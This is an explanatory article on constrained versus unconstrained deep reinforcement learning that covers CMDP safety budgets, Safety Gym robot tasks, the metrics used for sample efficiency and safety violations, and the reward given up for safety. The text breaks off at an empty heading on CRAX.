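# Sample efficiency and safety violations in unconstrained and constrained deep reinforcement learning

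## What are constrained and unconstrained reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and gradually comes to favour actions that bring more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. The agent usually has to try a harmful action before it can learn to avoid it, which matters little in a simulator but can be dangerous outside one. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm that could damage the plant or hurt people working nearby while it learns to assemble a new product.

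Unconstrained reinforcement learning trains an agent only to maximise reward. Constrained reinforcement learning, the most common form of safe reinforcement learning, also records unsafe events as a second number, called the cost. The agent is trained to maximise reward while keeping the cost within a limit.

### A robot, its goals and some hazards

Safety Gym is a set of simulated tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei released in 2019 with their paper *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It includes a simple robot named Point, which moves on a flat plane and has two controls, one for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Its task is to drive into a goal circle. Each time it succeeds, a new goal appears somewhere else. Other circles on the ground are hazards. They offer no physical resistance, and only the cost signal marks them as dangerous. The simulator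 shuffles the layout before every episode, so memorising one route does not help.

An environment step is one action by the agent, after which the environment returns a new state, a reward and a cost. Researchers count an agent's data in these steps. The robot earns reward for moving closer to the goal and more for reaching it. A step in which it touches a hazard is called unsafe and has a cost of 1, and all other steps have a cost of 0. An episode here lasts 1,000 steps, and its return is the sum of its rewards. The agent's policy, $\pi$, gives the probability of each possible action in each state. Training changes the policy, usually by adjusting the weights of the neural network that represents it.

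An unconstrained agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi), \qquad J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the length of the episode (1,000 for the robot), and $\tau$ is a trajectory, the full record of states and actions in one episode. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}$ denotes the average over all trajectories that the policy $\pi$ could produce, given random layouts and random choices of action. The formula does not include the cost, so if the short way to the goal leads through a hazard, the best policy under this objective goes through the hazard.

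### Three algorithms that maximise return

Nobody can solve this problem exactly when the policy is a neural network and the robot has continuous controls, so algorithms improve the policy gradually. Most safe methods add a safety mechanism to an existing algorithm of this kind, called the backbone. Three backbones recur throughout the literature.

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) comes from Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. It runs the current policy for a batch of steps and estimates the advantage $A(s,a)$ of each action $a$ taken in state $s$, meaning how much better that action is than the policy's average behaviour from the same state. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. These estimates are reliable only for policies close to the one that produced the data, and a large step can ruin a policy that was working.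 TRPO therefore limits how far each update may go:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}\,A(s,a)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\right)\right]\le\delta$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ. The policies within distance $\delta$ of the old one form the trust region.

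Two years later, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposed proximal policy optimization (PPO), which has the same purpose as TRPO but is much simpler. PPO computes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and clips it, typically to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. The objective therefore stops improving once a good action is more than 1.2 times as likely as before, or a bad action less than 0.8 times as likely. According to *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), this approximates a trust region without TRPO's heavier second-order computation. PPO makes several passes over each batch, then discards it and collects a new one with the updated policy. Both TRPO and PPO are on-policy, meaning they learn only from data collected with the current policy. For the Point robot, Ray and colleagues used batches of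 30,000 steps, so each round of updates used 30 new episodes.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is off-policy, so it also learns from data collected by earlier policies. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which the agent saves every transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and draws random batches from it for its updates. Old transitions stay useful because SAC learns a Q-function, an estimate of the future return after a given action in a given state. If a robot turns left in front of a hazard, the immediate result is the same whichever policy chose the turn. SAC trains two Q-functions and uses the lower estimate, since a single one tends to overestimate the return. It also adds a bonus for entropy, the randomness of the policy's choices, which keeps the agent exploring. Haarnoja and colleagues write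 that on-policy training tends to be more stable but needs more data. Reusing old data with neural networks reduces the need for new data but makes learning less stable, and much of SAC's design is meant to counter that instability.

### Adding a budget

The standard way to bring safety into the problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which the mathematician Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. A Markov decision process is the ordinary setting above, with its states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The constrained version adds a cost and a budget:

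$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\right] \le d$$

The cost at step $t$ is $c_t$, and $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected cost of an episode under policy $\pi$. The budget $d$ is the largest expected cost the designer allows. Ray and colleagues set $d = 25$ for all their constrained agents, so the robot may spend an average of 25 of its 1,000 steps (2.5%) in hazards. A violation is an expected or measured episode cost above the budget, so a single unsafe step is not itself a violation. A CMDP can also have several costs, each with its own budget, but Ray and colleagues combine theirs into one.

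The budget changes the solution only when the best unconstrained policy would exceed it. The constraint is then binding, and the agent has to give up some return to comply. If the best unconstrained policy touched hazards on only 15 steps per episode, it would be within the budget and would solve the constrained problem too.

A binding constraint can also change what kind of policy is best. In the ordinary problem, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that the best policy in a CMDP may have to randomise. Suppose the robot could drive only slowly, with 10 unsafe steps per episode, or fast, with 40. Driving fast in half the episodes would bring the average to exactly the budget of 25, whereas always driving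 slowly would leave some of the budget unused and always driving fast would exceed it.

Many papers, including work by Achiam and colleagues, multiply the reward and cost of step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. The budget then no longer limits the number of unsafe steps, because later steps add less to the total cost. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a hazard at step 500 adds less than 0.01.

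### Four demands that share the name of safety

"Safe" can mean quite different things in papers on safe reinforcement learning. For the robot with its budget of 25, it could mean any of four requirements.

| Demand | Condition | What it requires of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Safe final policy on average | $J_c(\pi_{\text{final}}) \le d$ | After training, at most 25 unsafe steps per episode on average |
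| Safe policies throughout training | $J_c(\pi_k) \le d$ for every policy $\pi_k$ in training | The same average for each policy it uses while learning, including the first |
| Safety in every episode | $P\left(\sum_t c_t \le d\right) = 1$ | Never more than 25 unsafe steps in any episode |
| No unsafe step at all | $P(c_t = 0) = 1$ for every $t$ | Never touching a hazard |

The CMDP objective covers only the demand in the top row. It defines which policies are acceptable but not how the agent finds one, and Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not by itself describe how to explore safely. The constraint also applies to an average, which can hide severe violations in individual episodes. A robot that drives nine clean episodes and then spends 250 steps of the tenth in a hazard averages 25 hazard steps per episode, which is exactly on budget.

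Achiam and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that every policy during learning satisfy the constraint. This is much harder, and Kushwaha and colleagues note that guarantees during learning typically need extra assumptions, such as well-behaved dynamics or a safe initial policy. Even this stricter requirement permits considerable harm. Ray and colleagues train the Point robot for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes. An agent that used exactly its budget of unsafe steps in every episode would take 250,000 of them without ever violating the constraint in expectation.

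A limit can also apply to every episode rather than to an average over episodes. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is equivalent to a limit on every step if one tracks the remaining budget. The robot starts an episode with 25 units and loses one for each unsafe step. The counter must never drop below zero, so the robot can take another unsafe step only if it has units left.

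Prohibiting every unsafe step suits cases where even one mistake is unacceptable, such as planetary exploration and medical treatment, which Wachi and colleagues mention. Their survey also distinguishes what the limit applies to from when it applies. Some methods with a limit per episode are guaranteed to meet it only after training has converged, whereas the problem in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires the agent to satisfy its constraints with probability 1 from the start of training. A claim that a method "satisfies safety constraints" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both what the limit applies to and when.

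These demands are mathematically related. The probability that an episode contains any unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, so a policy that meets a budget of 0.01 enters a hazard in at most one episode in a hundred. The reverse does not hold. A policy that enters a hazard in one episode in a hundred and stays there for 100 steps has an expected cost of 1. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that, with a suitable cost function, the average constraint implies the probabilistic one but is not equivalent to it. With a budget of zero, the average, episode and step constraints are equivalent for any given policy, because costs of 0 and 1 can average zero only if all of them are zero. According to Wachi and colleagues, stricter demands usually lower the return.

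### Why keep the cost apart from the reward?

Ray and colleagues argue against the simpler alternative of subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward and running PPO as usual. In engineering practice, they argue, making a system safe means keeping it away from the circumstances that lead to harm, and such a requirement is naturally a limit. Once the system meets the requirement, reducing the cost further brings no useful gain in safety. The budget $d$ expresses this directly, while a weighted sum has no standard way to include it.

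They see two further problems with a fixed penalty. The first is that the designer knows the safety level the application needs, say 25 unsafe steps, but cannot convert it into the right penalty before running the algorithm. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. The second is that even a penalty that eventually leads to a safe policy does not ensure that the earlier policies in training are safe.

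The argument about conversion is stronger than the one about training. The training argument weakens the case for fixed penalties, but it does not fully establish the case for the CMDP, whose objective also sets no requirements for training. However, an algorithm can respond to a separate cost signal while it learns, and researchers can report that signal by itself, for example as a cost rate (total cost in training divided by total environment steps).

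A more basic objection is that somebody still has to write the cost function. If it leaves out a danger, the agent can stay within its cost budget and still do harm. On this view, constraints only move the alignment problem, the problem of getting an agent to behave as its users intend, from the reward function to the cost function. For example, the easier version of the robot's task in Safety Gym includes a vase, which stands for a fragile object, but hitting it adds no cost. A robot could hit the vase in every episode and still count as safe.

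Ray and colleagues reply that constraints are compatible with research on this problem. Methods that use human data, such as people's rankings of different behaviours, to learn a reward function can learn a cost function in the same way. They also conjecture that separating what an agent should do from what it should not do makes the safety part easier to learn and to carry over to new tasks. For example, a robot's reward for assembling one product may be useless for the next, but a cost for striking a human applies to both. The compatibility is hard to dispute, but the benefits for learning and transfer remain a conjecture in their paper, and neither point helps an agent whose cost function is wrong.

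### The families of methods

Researchers have developed several methods to pursue the constrained objective or one of the stricter demands, and many algorithms combine these methods.

- Fixed penalties subtract a constant multiple of the cost from the reward.
- Lagrangian methods adjust that multiple during training, raising it when cost exceeds the budget and lowering it when cost falls below.
- Constrained policy updates, as in Achiam and colleagues' algorithm CPO, choose each update so that the predicted cost stays within the budget.
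- Off-policy safe methods add a learned estimate of future cost to algorithms such as SAC and reuse stored data.
- Model-based methods learn how the environment behaves and use that model to plan or to check what is safe to try.
- Safety filters and shields change or block an unsafe action before the agent executes it.
- Risk-sensitive methods control the worst outcomes, for instance the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes, where a CMDP controls the overall average.

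## How are sample efficiency and safety violations measured?

A training run produces a return curve and a cost curve, both plotted against the number of environment steps. To compare methods, researchers condense each curve into one or two numbers. The choice of measure matters because two reasonable measures can rank the same runs in opposite orders.

### Steps to a target and area under the curve

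The simplest measure of sample efficiency is the number of environment steps an agent takes before its return first reaches a chosen target. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) make this kind of comparison in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks that runs on graphics processors. They trained a four-legged robot with the same type of algorithm in CRAX and in Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. The return levelled off near 3,000 in both, after about 1.0 million steps in CRAX and 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium. The physics and the PPO implementations differed between the two, so the step counts reflect the whole set-up and not just the algorithm.

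The result also depends on the target. A low target favours a method that learns quickly and then stalls, while a high one leaves some methods without any score because they never get there. The area under the return curve avoids the choice. It is large if the agent reaches a high return early and keeps it. Tomilin and colleagues scale this area and call the result reward efficiency:

$$\text{reward efficiency} = \frac{\int_{0}^{M} R(t)\,dt}{M\,R_{\text{best}}}$$

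Here $R(t)$ is the average episode return after $t$ environment steps, and $M$ is the number of steps the curve covers. The term $R_{\text{best}}$ is the highest final return of any compared method on the task, where final return is the average return over the last 10% of the curve.

Suppose the best final return is 40. A method that reaches 30 almost immediately and stays there scores 0.75, while one whose return is 0 for the first half of training and 40 for the second scores 0.5, even though it ends with the better policy.

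These scores depend on which methods are compared. If a method with a final return of 80 is added, the two scores above fall to 0.375 and 0.25. The methods keep their order on that task, but their order by average score over several tasks can change. For example, if method A scores 0.8 and 0.4 on two tasks and method B scores 0.5 and 0.6, A has the higher mean, 0.60 against 0.55. Adding a third method that doubles the best return on the first task halves both scores there, so the means become 0.40 for A and 0.425 for B.

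Tomilin and colleagues exclude unconstrained PPO when they determine $R_{\text{best}}$. PPO ignores the budget, so on tasks where staying within the budget greatly reduces return, including PPO would push the scores of all constrained methods towards zero. Because PPO is excluded, reward efficiency does not measure how much return a method sacrificed for safety.

Both measures count interactions rather than computing time. Algorithms can take different amounts of time for the same number of interactions. On one CRAX task, 500 million steps took 13 minutes with PPO and 41 minutes with SAC. For safety, the number of interactions usually matters more. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) point out in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* that an agent that has to learn in real traffic or in health care must collect its data there, so sample efficiency determines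 how much that data costs.

### Final cost and cost rate

The most common safety measure is the average episode cost of the final policy. Tomilin and colleagues run 128 evaluation episodes and class a policy as safe if its average cost is below the budget of 25. With such a strict cut-off, a very small difference in cost can change a policy's classification. On the easiest version of their Point Goal task, PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier counted as safe with a cost of 24.9 and a return of 34.3, while FOCOPS, a method that constrains each policy update, counted as unsafe with a cost of 25.1 and a return of 37.2.

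A graded measure of violation avoids a sharp cutoff at the budget. Ray and colleagues take the amount by which the final cost exceeds the budget and divide it by the same amount for unconstrained PPO. A score of 0 means that the policy is within the budget, and a score of 1 means that it exceeds the budget by as much as PPO does. They also divide return and cost rate by PPO's values, which lets them average over tasks with different scales.

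Final cost does not include safety violations from earlier in training. In the CRAX task Humanoid Velocity, a two-legged robot has to walk without breaking a speed limit. Tomilin and colleagues examined the training of four constrained methods on this task. All four met the cost budget at the end, but three had exceeded it earlier.

Achiam and colleagues dealt with training by looking at the cost curves and preferring methods with fewer or smaller spikes. Other early papers counted every entry into an unsafe state. Ray and colleagues proposed the cost rate, which turns such a count into an average:

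$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{total cost during training}}{\text{total environment steps}}$$

Ray and colleagues call this choice "nonobvious and potentially controversial" and give several reasons for it. A lower cost rate means that fewer unsafe things happened per step. Unlike total cost, the rate can be compared between runs of different lengths. It also counts cost incurred within the budget, which they want because equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk, whether above or below the limit. Finally, the rate is easy to compare with the budget. If $T_{\text{ep}}$ is the average episode length, the average training episode was within the budget exactly when $\rho_c T_{\text{ep}} \le d$.

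Ray and colleagues also admit two weaknesses of the cost rate. First, a long run can hide frequent violations early in training. For example, an agent that takes unsafe steps 10% of the time for its first million steps and 1% of the time for the next nine million finishes with a cost rate of 0.019, below the 0.025 that a budget of 25 allows in 1,000-step episodes. Second, a run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one, although the steady run is preferable.

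### Cost above the budget

Cumulative excess cost responds to such swings because it counts only the cost above the budget. The CRAX version is:

$$\text{average excess} = \frac{1}{M}\int_{0}^{M}\frac{\max\left(0,\;C(t)-d\right)}{d}\,dt$$

where $C(t)$ is the average episode cost after $t$ steps. A value of 0 means that the cost never rose above the budget. A value of 0.5 means that the overshoot, averaged over all of training, was half the budget. Costs below the budget earn no credit.

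Three hypothetical runs illustrate the difference from cost rate. Each lasts 10 million steps, split into 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, with a cost budget of 25. In run X, every episode has a cost of 25. Run Y alternates between a policy with a cost of 0 per episode and one with a cost of 50. In run Z, every episode has a cost of 30.

| Run | Episode cost | Cost rate | Average excess, as a share of the budget | Unsafe steps in total |
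|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 25 | 0.025 | 0 | 250,000 |
| Y | 0 and 50 in turn | 0.025 | 0.5 | 250,000 |
| Z | 30 | 0.030 | 0.2 | 300,000 |

Run Y is as good as X and better than Z on cost rate, but it is the worst of the three on average excess. Run X has a perfect excess score despite its 250,000 unsafe steps (10 million × 0.025) because all of them are within the budget.

The right ranking of Y and Z depends on how the harm arises. If each unsafe step does the same small amount of damage, such as wear on a part, Z is worse because it has more unsafe steps. If the harm comes from going far over the limit, Y is worse. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives the example of automated anaesthesia, where even a few severe breaches of a threshold could do irreversible harm.

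Average excess depends on how many episodes are averaged into each point of the cost curve. If every point averages 1,000 episodes, run Y appears as a flat line at 25 and its excess disappears. If every point is a single episode, excess can be positive even when the constraint is satisfied. For example, a fixed policy that costs 0 or 50 at random has an expected cost of 25, which satisfies the constraint, but an excess of 0.5. Tomilin and colleagues log cost once every million steps, so their measure may miss much faster swings.

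### Can a safe episode make up for an unsafe one?

The same distinction divides the theory of constrained reinforcement learning. Theorists prove limits on the violation that an algorithm accumulates while it learns, and they can add it up in two ways. For policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$, used for one episode each:

$$V_{\text{weak}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(J_c(\pi_k)-d\right), \qquad V_{\text{strong}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\left(J_c(\pi_k)-d,\;0\right)$$

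Episodes below the budget can offset episodes above it in the weak sum, but not in the strong sum. Run Y has a weak violation of 0 and a strong violation of 125,000, whereas run Z has 50,000 on both. Cost rate is a form of the weak sum, since the condition $\rho_c T_{\text{ep}} \le d$ holds when the weak sum of the measured costs is zero or negative. CRAX's excess measure is a form of the strong sum.

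Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) argue in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that the weak sum is inadequate whenever an agent has to learn without a simulator. If a vehicle crashes into a wall, driving too cautiously in the next episode does not repair the damage. Earlier guarantees for primal-dual algorithms, which adjust a policy and its penalty multiplier together, covered only the weak sum. An algorithm could satisfy those guarantees and still be unsafe in every second episode, as run Y is.

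They tested whether this happens in practice on a small random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, in which reward and safety conflicted. The standard primal-dual algorithm kept swinging above and below the limit for as long as it ran (the section on Lagrangian methods explains why), while a version with extra terms to damp the swings settled down. The standard algorithm did better on the weak sum and the damped one did better on the strong sum, so the choice of measure reversed their ranking, though only on a toy problem and over five runs.

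Müller and colleagues also proved that the strong violation of their algorithm grows no faster than about $K^{0.93}$, where $K$ is the number of episodes. Because this is slower than $K$, the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero. The bound also limits the number of bad episodes, since a strong violation of at most $V$ means that at most $V/\varepsilon$ episodes can exceed the budget by $\varepsilon$ or more. The algorithm is guaranteed to be safe in most episodes but not all, because the agent starts without knowing which actions are unsafe.

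A bound with an exponent of 0.93 is weak, however. The bound on average violation falls as $K^{-0.07}$, so reducing it tenfold takes about $10^{14}$ times as many episodes. Müller and colleagues found that their algorithm did better in simulation than this theory predicts.

Zuo and colleagues greatly improved the bound with FlexDOME, an algorithm that aims for a stricter limit than the real one and relaxes this safety margin as it learns. Apart from logarithmic factors, its strong violation does not grow with the length of training, while its shortfall in return grows as $K^{5/6}$. Earlier work had used safety margins to control the weak sum, which only requires the margins to offset the violations in total. For the strong sum, a surplus in one episode cannot offset a deficit in another, so the margin must shrink no faster than the errors in each episode. The proof and experiments cover only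 problems with a finite number of states and actions, so the result does not extend to agents with neural networks.

Cancellation can affect return as well. An agent that exceeds the budget may earn more than the best safe policy, and this surplus can hide other episodes in which it earned less. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026), which studies how to choose among controllers under a budget, proves that the chosen policy can beat the best safe one only in rounds where it exceeds the budget, and by at most a fixed multiple of the excess. The hidden shortfall is therefore at most the strong violation divided by the Slater constant, the largest margin by which any policy can satisfy the constraint.

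### Episodes without any unsafe step

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, use two measures for tasks in which no unsafe step is acceptable. Safety probability is the share of episodes with zero cost. Safe reward is the average return after the return of every episode with any cost has been replaced by zero:

$$\text{safe reward} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\mathbf{1}[C_i=0]$$

where $R_i$ and $C_i$ are the return and cost of episode $i$, and $\mathbf{1}[C_i=0]$ is 1 for an episode without cost and 0 otherwise.

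The ranking of the three invented runs changes again under this standard. Half of run Y's episodes are free of unsafe steps, and none of X's or Z's are. If "safe" instead meant a cost of at most 25, X would score 100%, Y 50% and Z 0%. A share of safe episodes therefore needs a stated threshold.

Wagner and colleagues tested their own algorithm, SB-TRPO, against ten others, all with a cost limit of zero. On the hardest Point Goal task in Safety-Gymnasium, four of the methods had these averages over five runs:

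| Method | Return | Episode cost | Safety probability | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 0.34 | 2.2 |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 0.68 | 1.6 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 0.86 | −1.3 |

CUP, another method that constrains its policy updates, has the highest return but earned most of it in episodes with unsafe steps. Safe reward is not sufficient by itself either. FOCOPS has the highest safe reward because it earned a lot in its safe episodes, although about two thirds of its episodes were unsafe. Wagner and colleagues therefore read the two measures together and, when they pick the best safe reward, consider only methods with a safety probability of at least 0.5. Safe reward can also favor unsafe episodes when returns are negative. An unsafe episode counts as 0, which is better than a safe episode with a return of −1.5, so CPO's unsafe episodes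 slightly improve its score.

### The worst episodes and the longest unsafe runs

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst share of outcomes, such as the most costly half of all episodes, so it can reveal bad episodes that an overall average hides. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) reports both the average cost and the CVaR for Circle2D, a simple navigation task it introduces. On the easiest level, the final policies of TRPO with a Lagrangian multiplier had an average cost of 11.6, while the worst half of the episodes averaged 23.2, so the other half must have averaged close to zero.

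Eckel and colleagues also consider how cost is spread within an episode. They compare two paths with similar total costs. One stays in the forbidden zone for up to 8 steps in a row, and the other crosses its edge several times, for at most 3 steps at a time. They argue that the long stay is more harmful and that the brief crossings teach the agent more about where the boundary lies. Their measure, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), captures this difference:

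$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau}\right]$$

For each episode $\tau$, $m_\tau$ is the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, $l_\tau$ is the episode's length, and the score is $m_\tau / l_\tau$. In a 50-step episode, the two paths would score 0.16 and 0.06. The calculation takes the highest score in each batch of episodes, $D$, and averages these scores over batches. Eckel and colleagues do this separately for each third of training and keep only the highest-scoring batches so that the result reflects the most dangerous moments.

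EMCC can distinguish between runs that have the same cost rate. On the hardest level of Circle2D, CPO and WCSAC, a version of SAC that limits the CVaR of cost, both had a cost rate of 0.11, but in the last third of training CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. Dividing by episode length also helps when episodes can end early. If a one-legged hopping robot falls over after 100 steps, 20 of them unsafe, its episode cost is 20, which is within a budget of 25 even though the robot was unsafe for a fifth of the episode.

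A low EMCC does not imply a safe policy. On three Circle2D levels, TRPO with a multiplier had the lowest scores late in training because it had learned to drive straight through the forbidden zone by the shortest route. Its final cost was about 9, against a limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC next to the cost curve. Their comparison of on-policy and off-policy methods also puts on-policy methods at a disadvantage unrelated to safety. The on-policy batches contained at least ten episodes and the off-policy batches only one, and the maximum of ten scores tends to be higher than a single score. The results are also based on only three runs per method.

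### Cost in data collection and cost in tests

Every measure above also depends on which episodes it includes. For an on-policy method, the choice hardly matters as long as the policy still chooses actions randomly in tests, because the same policy collects the data and is evaluated. An off-policy method can collect data with a policy that deliberately tries uncertain actions, then test one that chooses the actions that seem best. Li and colleagues therefore apply the budget to both policies and report their costs separately.

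Their driving experiments show how much the two can differ. They trained five methods for 512,000 steps in SMARTS, a traffic simulator, then ran 2,000 test episodes with each. The table gives the number of times the car collided or left the road in two of the scenarios. The counts for data collection omit the first 5,120 steps.

| Method | Intersection: data collection | Intersection: tests | Overtaking: data collection | Overtaking: tests |
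|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID (on-policy) | 4,969 | 205 | 3,697 | 427 |
| SACLag | 1,755 | 35 | 1,570 | 196 |
| CAL | 739 | 24 | 1,544 | 193 |
| TQC-ORAC | 3,589 | 19 | 3,215 | 100 |
| COX-Q | 1,123 | 14 | 1,665 | 103 |

At the intersection, TQC-ORAC had almost five times as many accidents as CAL while it collected data. It had slightly fewer in tests, but a difference of 19 against 24 in 2,000 episodes could easily be chance. TQC-ORAC explores optimistically, which means it seeks out actions that might bring more reward, and it has no limit on the safety cost of doing so. In the overtaking scenario, there were clear differences in both phases, with TQC-ORAC having more accidents than CAL during data collection and fewer in tests. The car ran out of time before it reached its goal in 887 of TQC-ORAC's 2,000 test episodes, which explains the better test result. Li and colleagues trained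 each method only once in this simulator, so another run might give different numbers.

Whether safety violations during training matter, or only those by the trained policy, depends on where the agent learns. Wagner and colleagues assume training in a simulator and evaluate only the resulting policy. Ray and colleagues expect more training to move into the real world, and argue that a measure of safety during learning must include all of the agent's experience. At the intersection, an evaluation that used only separate test episodes would report 19 accidents and omit the 3,589 that occurred during training.

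## How much reward does safety cost, compared with an unconstrained agent?

A budget rules out some policies and adds none, so it either lowers the best achievable return or leaves it unchanged. Let $J^*(d)$ be the highest return of any policy within the budget $d$, and $J^*(\infty)$ the highest return without a budget. The price of safety is then:

$$\text{price}(d) = J^*(\infty) - J^*(d)$$

Nobody can compute these two terms for a robot controlled by a neural network. Researchers instead train an unconstrained agent, $\pi_u$, and a constrained one, $\pi_c$, and compare their returns. The gap they measure combines the price with whatever each algorithm failed to learn:

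$$J_r(\pi_u) - J_r(\pi_c) = \text{price}(d) + \left[J^*(d) - J_r(\pi_c)\right] - \left[J^*(\infty) - J_r(\pi_u)\right]$$

A constrained algorithm that learns badly makes safety look expensive, and an unconstrained algorithm that learns badly makes it look cheap. Both have happened.

### Safety Gym in 2019

Ray and colleagues made the first large comparison of this kind, on 18 environments. The robots were Point, the wheeled Car and the four-legged Doggo. Each robot had three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing the highlighted button and pushing a box to a goal), and each task had two levels, the second with many more dangers. Depending on the task, the dangers included hazard circles, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins.

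"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" compares TRPO and PPO without constraints, a Lagrangian version of each, and CPO. Training lasted 10 million steps for the Point and Car robots and 100 million for Doggo, with a safety-violation budget of 25 and three runs per environment. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, on a scale where unconstrained PPO scores 1.

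| Method | Return | Cost rate | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.004 | 1.132 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.646 | 0.593 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.245 | 0.026 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.265 | 0.018 |

The two Lagrangian methods came close to the budget and had about a quarter of PPO's unsafe steps, but they earned only a quarter to a third of its return. TRPO-Lagrangian seems to give up slightly less return than PPO-Lagrangian partly because TRPO is a stronger base algorithm than PPO. It kept about 30% of TRPO's return. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) later avoided this ambiguity by building every safe method in its benchmark on TRPO and using unconstrained TRPO as the baseline.

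CPO's return of 0.784 is weak evidence of how much reward an agent must give up to be safe, because CPO also exceeded the budget, and its excess was 59% of PPO's. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors, which the section on constrained policy updates covers. Under their ranking rule, any agent that exceeds the budget ranks below any agent that stays within it, whatever their returns.

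The averages also hide large differences between robots and levels. These are the returns, again relative to PPO:

| Environments | TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 1.436 | 0.348 | 0.565 | 1.005 |
| Car | 1.158 | 0.373 | 0.374 | 0.794 |
| Doggo | 0.688 | 0.0 | 0.054 | 0.552 |
| Level 1 | 1.127 | 0.354 | 0.509 | 0.946 |
| Level 2 | 1.061 | 0.126 | 0.153 | 0.621 |

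On Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.0. Unconstrained agents learned to walk with this robot, and constrained agents learned to avoid hazards with the two simpler robots, Point and Car, but the constrained algorithms struggled to learn both at once. A legged robot that never learns to walk has a return near zero even if the budget allows a good policy, so the 0.0 is probably due more to a failure to learn than to the budget itself. It also lowers the overall average considerably. Over Point and Car alone, PPO-Lagrangian achieved 36% of PPO's return.

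Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and warn that the results may not show each one at its best. Their numbers are best read as the performance of 2019 methods with modest tuning.

### The same budget on different tasks

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added new robots and tasks and reported results for each task. In its six velocity tasks, a robot earns reward for running forward and incurs cost for exceeding a speed limit. PPO-Lagrangian reduced cost by 98% and reward by 45% compared with PPO on these tasks. On five circle tasks, which reward moving in a circle within set boundaries, it kept 77% to 86% of PPO's reward. On the five button tasks, it kept 22% at best and almost nothing on most. It exceeded the cost budget on two circle tasks and two button tasks, so the figures for those groups somewhat understate the reward lost by staying within budget.

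A budget of 20 had similarly uneven effects in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), where a Lagrangian agent earned 23.5 on the Goal task but only 1.8 on Push and 2.6 on Button. Every method did so badly on Push and Button that the comparison could not separate good methods from bad ones, which is an argument for setting a separate budget for each task.

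In some of Ji and colleagues' results, the constrained agent earned more reward than the unconstrained one. When the Point robot had to push a box, a Lagrangian method called RCPO earned 5.3 times as much as unconstrained PPO while staying within the budget. The best unconstrained policy can never earn less than the best constrained one, so PPO's return must have been far below the maximum and can serve only as a reference point, not as an upper limit.

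### CRAX in 2026

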